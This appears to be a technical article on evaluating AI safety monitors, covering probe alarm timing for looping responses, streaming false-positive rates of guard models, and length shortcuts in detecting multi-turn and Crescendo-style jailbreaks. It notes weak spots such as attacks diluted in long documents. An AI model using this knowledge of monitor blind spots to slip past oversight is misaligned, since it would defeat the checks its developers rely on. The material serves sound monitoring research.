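
Sequence-level AUROC uses the right unit for judging finished responses, but it doesn't measure performance at the chosen threshold or when the probe raises an alarm.

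### Measuring when the alarm comes

De Negri and colleagues built PREWARN, an evaluation protocol that measures the timing of a monitor's alarms. It works for any failure that begins at an identifiable token, called the onset. The developer sets the threshold on validation data to keep one kind of error within a chosen limit, runs the monitor on test data, and compares the position of each first alarm with the onset.

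They applied it to responses that loop until they reach the 4,096-token limit, using three models to sample ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. In the main test set, 3% of responses from Apertus, 8% from Llama and 9% from Mistral were loops. They set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses raised an alarm. The probes were linear. To train them to react early, the labels were positive starting 256 tokens before the onset, which is the first token of the first loop.

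The table compares one probe per model with a rule that uses only response length. The rule flags the last token of any response that reaches the length limit and no other tokens.

| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Loops detected | First alarm before onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.9990 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
| Apertus | Probe | 0.9994 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
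| Llama | Length rule | 0.9988 | 100% | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama | Probe | 0.9986 | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | Length rule | 0.9995 | 100% | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
| Mistral | Probe | 0.9916 | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The length rule has an almost perfect AUROC because every loop reaches the limit and very few healthy responses do. On Llama and Mistral, it scores higher than the probe. But it can't save computation, because it flags a loop only after the response has ended.

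Some alarms would precede the onset by chance. If the monitor flagged tokens at random, the first alarm would come before the onset in 25% of the loops it caught for Apertus, 34% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. The Mistral probe does a little better than chance, but it mostly detects loops that have already started.

In a second experiment, De Negri and colleagues changed when a probe's alarms fired without changing its AUROC. They took its token scores on Apertus and either shuffled them within each response or set all but the highest to the minimum. Both changes preserve the highest score in each response, which fixes the AUROC and the threshold. The AUROC was 0.9998 in every case, but the first alarm came before the onset in 24% of loops with the original scores, 96% with shuffled scores and 1% with only the highest score left. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, because it moves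 scores from the end of a response to the start, but it shows how little one can infer about timing from the AUROC.

The validation metric can affect which probe a developer chooses. De Negri and colleagues trained Apertus probes in 27 ways and compared their rankings on validation data with their test ranking by warning coverage, which is the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that a probe flags. The correlation with the test ranking was only 0.33 when they ranked the probes by AUROC on validation data, but 0.94 when they ranked them by warning coverage.

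Warning coverage is a token metric and can also mislead. Training small adapters in the model's layers below the Apertus probe raised the probe's warning coverage from 19% to 52%, but the share of loops with an alarm before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm, and the probe also flagged 35% of the tokens before the warning window, up from 6%. If the monitor stops the response at its first alarm, the share of loops it stops before the onset is a better metric than warning coverage for choosing a probe.

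Timing also depends on the false-alarm budget. For the Llama probe, the share of detected loops with an early alarm was 18% at a budget of 1%, 59% at 5% and 72% at 10%, all with the same AUROC. A report of early warning is therefore incomplete without the budget, which largely determines the result.

The early alarms were less reliable on prompts from two new sources, where the share fell from 59% to 20% for Llama and from 26% to 12% for Mistral. The false-alarm rate on these prompts was 0.3%, far below the budget, so the threshold was too strict for them. Lowering it would probably have restored some of the early alarms.

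Errors in the onset labels can make a monitor look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the onsets, and reviewers then read every test response that had reached the limit and received a verdict. They agreed with 97% to 99% of Claude's verdicts that a response was looping, but found that Claude had marked the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late in ten Apertus responses. When the onset is marked too late, an alarm inside the loop can count as an early warning. On the new sources, the Apertus probe gave early alarms for 58% of loops using Claude's labels and 46% using the reviewers' labels, although there were only about 25 loops.

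De Negri and colleagues cite a similar case from medicine. A widely used sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUROC was 0.47 on predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment for sepsis. The model's predictions seem to have depended partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

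### Requiring several flags in a row

Developers often suppress stray false alarms by requiring several flagged tokens in a row. This changes the alarm rule, so the developer has to set the threshold again. With the old threshold, a monitor that waits for 64 flags in a row raises its alarm at least 63 tokens after the first flag and produces fewer false alarms than its budget allows.

De Negri and colleagues did reset the threshold, and their results show how far token metrics and alarms can diverge. For the Mistral probe, moving from one flag to 64 in a row had these effects at the same 5% budget:

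| | One flag | 64 flags in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens flagged in the 256 before the onset | 3% | 41% |
| Tokens flagged after the onset | 57% | 96% |
| First alarm before the onset | 26% | 26% |
| Median first alarm after the onset | 108 tokens | 114 tokens |

Many of the extra flags come before a run of 64 is complete, when the monitor can't act yet. Someone who read only the first two rows would think the probe had improved enormously.

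The mistake does more harm in the other direction. If an engineer removes the 64-token requirement to make the monitor react faster but keeps the lower threshold, every isolated flag will raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate will far exceed the allowed rate.

### False alarms before the response is finished

A streaming monitor needs a false-positive rate that counts alarms at any point in the response. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, define the streaming false-positive rate as

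$$\text{SFPR}=\frac{\text{safe responses with at least one flagged prefix}}{\text{all safe responses}},$$

where a prefix is the part of the response generated so far. This is the sequence-level false-positive rate of a monitor that acts on its first alarm.

They measured it for guards that are language models and read text instead of activations. Each guard judged the response after every chunk, and chunks end at punctuation marks, including commas. An average response had 16 chunks of about ten tokens. The table compares the streaming false-positive rate with the F1 score on finished responses. F1 combines precision and detection rate. XSTest is a public test for excessive caution. StreamSafe is Yu and colleagues' own dataset, and its responses include the model's reasoning.

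| Guard | Test set | F1, finished responses | Streaming false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | XSTest | 94.7% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | StreamSafe | 95.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | StreamSafe | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | StreamSafe | 95.8% | 7.4% |

WildGuard has nearly the same F1 on both test sets, but its streaming false-positive rate is eight times as high on StreamSafe. GPT-5.5 and WildGuard perform almost equally on finished StreamSafe responses but very differently during streaming.

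The F1 score also limits how many false positives WildGuard can have produced on finished responses. The StreamSafe test set has 683 safe and 517 unsafe responses. Even if WildGuard caught every unsafe one, an F1 of 95.4% allows only about 50 false positives, or 7.3% of the safe responses. Its false-positive rate in streaming is at least six times that.

More checks create more chances for error, but they are probably not the only cause. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen are built to judge complete responses, and a partial response that discusses a dangerous request may look harmful until the refusal appears. The guard that Yu and colleagues trained on both partial and complete responses had an average streaming rate of 7.4% over five test sets. It had an advantage on StreamSafe because it was trained on data from the same collection.

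A streaming false-positive rate holds only for the checking schedule used to measure it. Checking every token instead of every chunk can add alarms but can't remove any, so a rate measured on chunks may be too low for a probe that acts on tokens. The rate also depends on how uncertain verdicts are counted. Yu and colleagues' guard could output "uncertain", and they counted this as an alarm in the streaming tests, which catches more harm early but also stops more safe responses.

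Their measure of early detection counts an unsafe response as detected within two sentences if any alarm comes by then, even if the harmful part starts later. WildGuard flagged 48% of unsafe StreamSafe responses at the first chunk, but some of these may be false alarms like those it raises on safe responses. Comparing the alarms with a labeled onset of harm, as PREWARN does, would separate false alarms from correct detections.

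### Testing whether the probe measures length

A monitor can have a good AUROC just because positive texts are longer, as De Negri and colleagues' random baseline did. Suppose 80% of harmful texts and 20% of benign texts are long, and a probe scores every long text above every short one but otherwise scores at random. Its AUROC is 0.80 on the whole test set and 0.50 among texts of similar length.

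Three tests can reveal this:

1. Rank the test set by length alone and compute the AUROC. If it is close to the probe's, the test set can't show that the probe detects anything else.
2. Report false-positive and detection rates separately for each range of lengths. Garg and colleagues' breakdown into fifths, for instance, showed where false positives on long responses were hiding behind an average of 5%.
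3. Compare positive and negative texts of the same length, drawn from the same source where possible.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) give an extreme example in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They score a conversation by combining three signals: how far it has drifted from its opening topic, how much sensitive information it has revealed, and whether the model's refusals are becoming rarer. On CoSafe, a public dataset, the highest combined score in each conversation had an AUROC of 0.9999. But the number of user turns alone gives an AUROC of 1, because all 750 gradual attacks in the dataset have three user turns and all 1,050 negative examples have one.

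They then compared the same 750 attacks with 132 benign chats that also had three user turns. The AUROC fell to 0.083, far below chance. Ordinary chats often change topic, which raises the drift signal, while attacks tend to stay on topic.

The fall has two causes, because the comparison changed both the length and the content of the negative examples. Many of the original negatives were single-turn direct attacks, while the new ones were harmless chats. Mishra and colleagues' benchmark is a cleaner test because every conversation has eight user turns and each type of attack has benign counterparts on similar topics. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.598 on that benchmark (95% interval 0.527 to 0.667).

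Even that figure is an average of very different results. The AUROC was 0.985 for attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and 1.000 for attacks that gradually wear down refusals, but 0.159 for attacks that piece together private facts about a person. The benign counterparts of this last type were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more recognisable names than the attacks did. Differences like this can remain as shortcuts after lengths are matched.

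Conversations with the same number of turns may still differ in length. Mishra and colleagues trained a small neural network on synthetic conversations and tested it on human-written attacks and benign chats, all with three user turns. Its AUROC was 0.919, but the network takes the length of each response in tokens as an input, so it could still use length if responses to attacks tend to be longer or shorter. The attacks and the chats also came from different collections. A threshold chosen to catch 90% of the synthetic attacks caught only 21% of the human-written ones.

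A classifier can still use length after it is removed from the inputs, if other inputs depend on it. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) tried to predict which jailbreak attempts succeed from the path a conversation takes through an embedding space, where similar messages are close together. The study generated 7,525 attempts with Crescendo, a method that approaches a forbidden request in small steps. Successful attempts stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.991 with or without the number of turns as an input, because the total length of the path carried the same information. A probe's maximum or accumulated score can also depend on length.

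They then kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To estimate how much of the original result came from length, they assumed that length and shape are independent within each class and normally distributed with equal variances. If $d$ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad d^2_{\text{full}}=d^2_{\text{length}}+d^2_{\text{shape}}.$$

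An AUROC of 0.991 gives $d_{\text{full}}=3.35$, and 0.70 gives $d_{\text{shape}}=0.74$. Length therefore accounts for $1-0.74^2/3.35^2$, or about 95%, of the squared distance.

The 95% is a rough estimate because every failure has the same number of turns, so the turn counts are far from normally distributed. The two AUROCs also come from different sets of conversations. Overall, 70% of attempts succeeded, compared with only 22% of those that lasted six turns. Late successes may be harder to tell from failures than early ones, which could explain some of the fall in AUROC. It is still safe to conclude that length dominated the first result, and Ozmen and Majumdar sensibly recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths.

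Length can be a legitimate signal. For example, reaching the token limit is part of what makes a response a loop. But a monitor that relies on length will react late, and its error rates will change whenever typical lengths change.

### What to report

Readers can judge a deployed probe only if they know the unit of each number. A report should include:

- the unit of the training labels, such as a token or a whole conversation, and who or what assigned them;
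- the pooling rule in training and the one in use, with their settings;
- the alarm rule, including how often the monitor checks, how many flags it requires and what an alarm does;
- the threshold, the false-alarm budget, and the source and number of the sequences and users in the calibration data;
- the distribution of lengths in the training data, calibration data, test data and live traffic, preferably as a median, a 95th percentile and a maximum;
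- the false-positive rate for the unit on which the monitor acts, with counts and a 95% interval, both overall and by length and topic;
- the detection rate at the same threshold, also with counts and an interval;
- for a streaming monitor, the time of the first alarm relative to the onset, and the share of positive cases with no alarm at all;
- the AUROC of length alone, and the probe's AUROC on texts of matched length.

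For the programming assistant that ends conversations about cyberattacks, the main lines of such a report could read: "We set the threshold at 5.9 on the highest moving average in a conversation, using 10,000 benign conversations from 10,000 users. The probe raised false alarms in 14 of 30,000 new conversations, or 0.047% (0.026% to 0.078%). In conversations about computer security, it raised false alarms in 9 of 1,500, or 0.6% (0.3% to 1.1%). It detected 410 of 500 attacks, or 82% (78% to 85%)."

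Counts also let readers check whether the reported figures are consistent. If a monitor has a false-positive rate $f$ at a detection rate $d$, its AUROC can't exceed $1-f(1-d)$. In their comparison of three-turn conversations, Mishra and colleagues report that one network has an AUROC of 0.992 and a false-positive rate of 45% at 90% detection, but those two rates would limit the AUROC to 0.955. The network must have detected at least 98% of attacks at that threshold, perhaps because many scores were tied. Reporting the achieved detection rate as well as the target would have explained the discrepancy.

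### Finding the cause of a problem

The same symptom can have several causes, so the last column gives a test that would confirm the likeliest one.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Long benign texts raise many more alarms than short ones | The alarm depends on the highest score, with a threshold set on shorter texts | Pad the same benign texts to several lengths with similar material and compare alarm rates |
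| Short benign texts raise more alarms than long ones | The monitor averages scores, with a threshold set on longer texts | Cut long benign texts to short lengths and compute the averages again |
| The monitor misses attacks inside long documents | Harmless tokens dilute the score | Place one attack in documents of increasing length; the sequence score falls while the highest token score stays high |
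| The token-level false-positive rate is tiny, but many texts raise alarms | Flagged tokens are spread over many texts | Count the flagged tokens in each text that raises an alarm |
| There are few false alarms on finished responses but many during streaming | The threshold was set on final scores | Compare the highest running score with the final score on the same benign responses |
| The AUROC is high, but alarms come too late | The probe reacts to the failure itself, or the threshold is too strict | Measure first alarms against labeled onsets at several false-alarm budgets |
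| The AUROC is almost perfect on a new test set | Positive and negative examples differ in length or source | Rank by length alone, then compare matched texts from one source |
| The overall false-alarm rate is on target, but some users complain repeatedly | False alarms are concentrated in a few topics | Break down alarms by topic and by user |
| The ranking holds on new data, but the error rates change | The scores have shifted | Label a sample and compare the scores of each class with those in the calibration data |
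| The alarm rate jumps after a software update | The update changed the model, the smoothing or the token positions the probe reads | Run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations and compare token scores, then sequence scores |
| The false-positive rate is low, but few alarms are real | Positive cases are rare in live traffic | Estimate the base rate from a labeled sample and calculate the expected precision |
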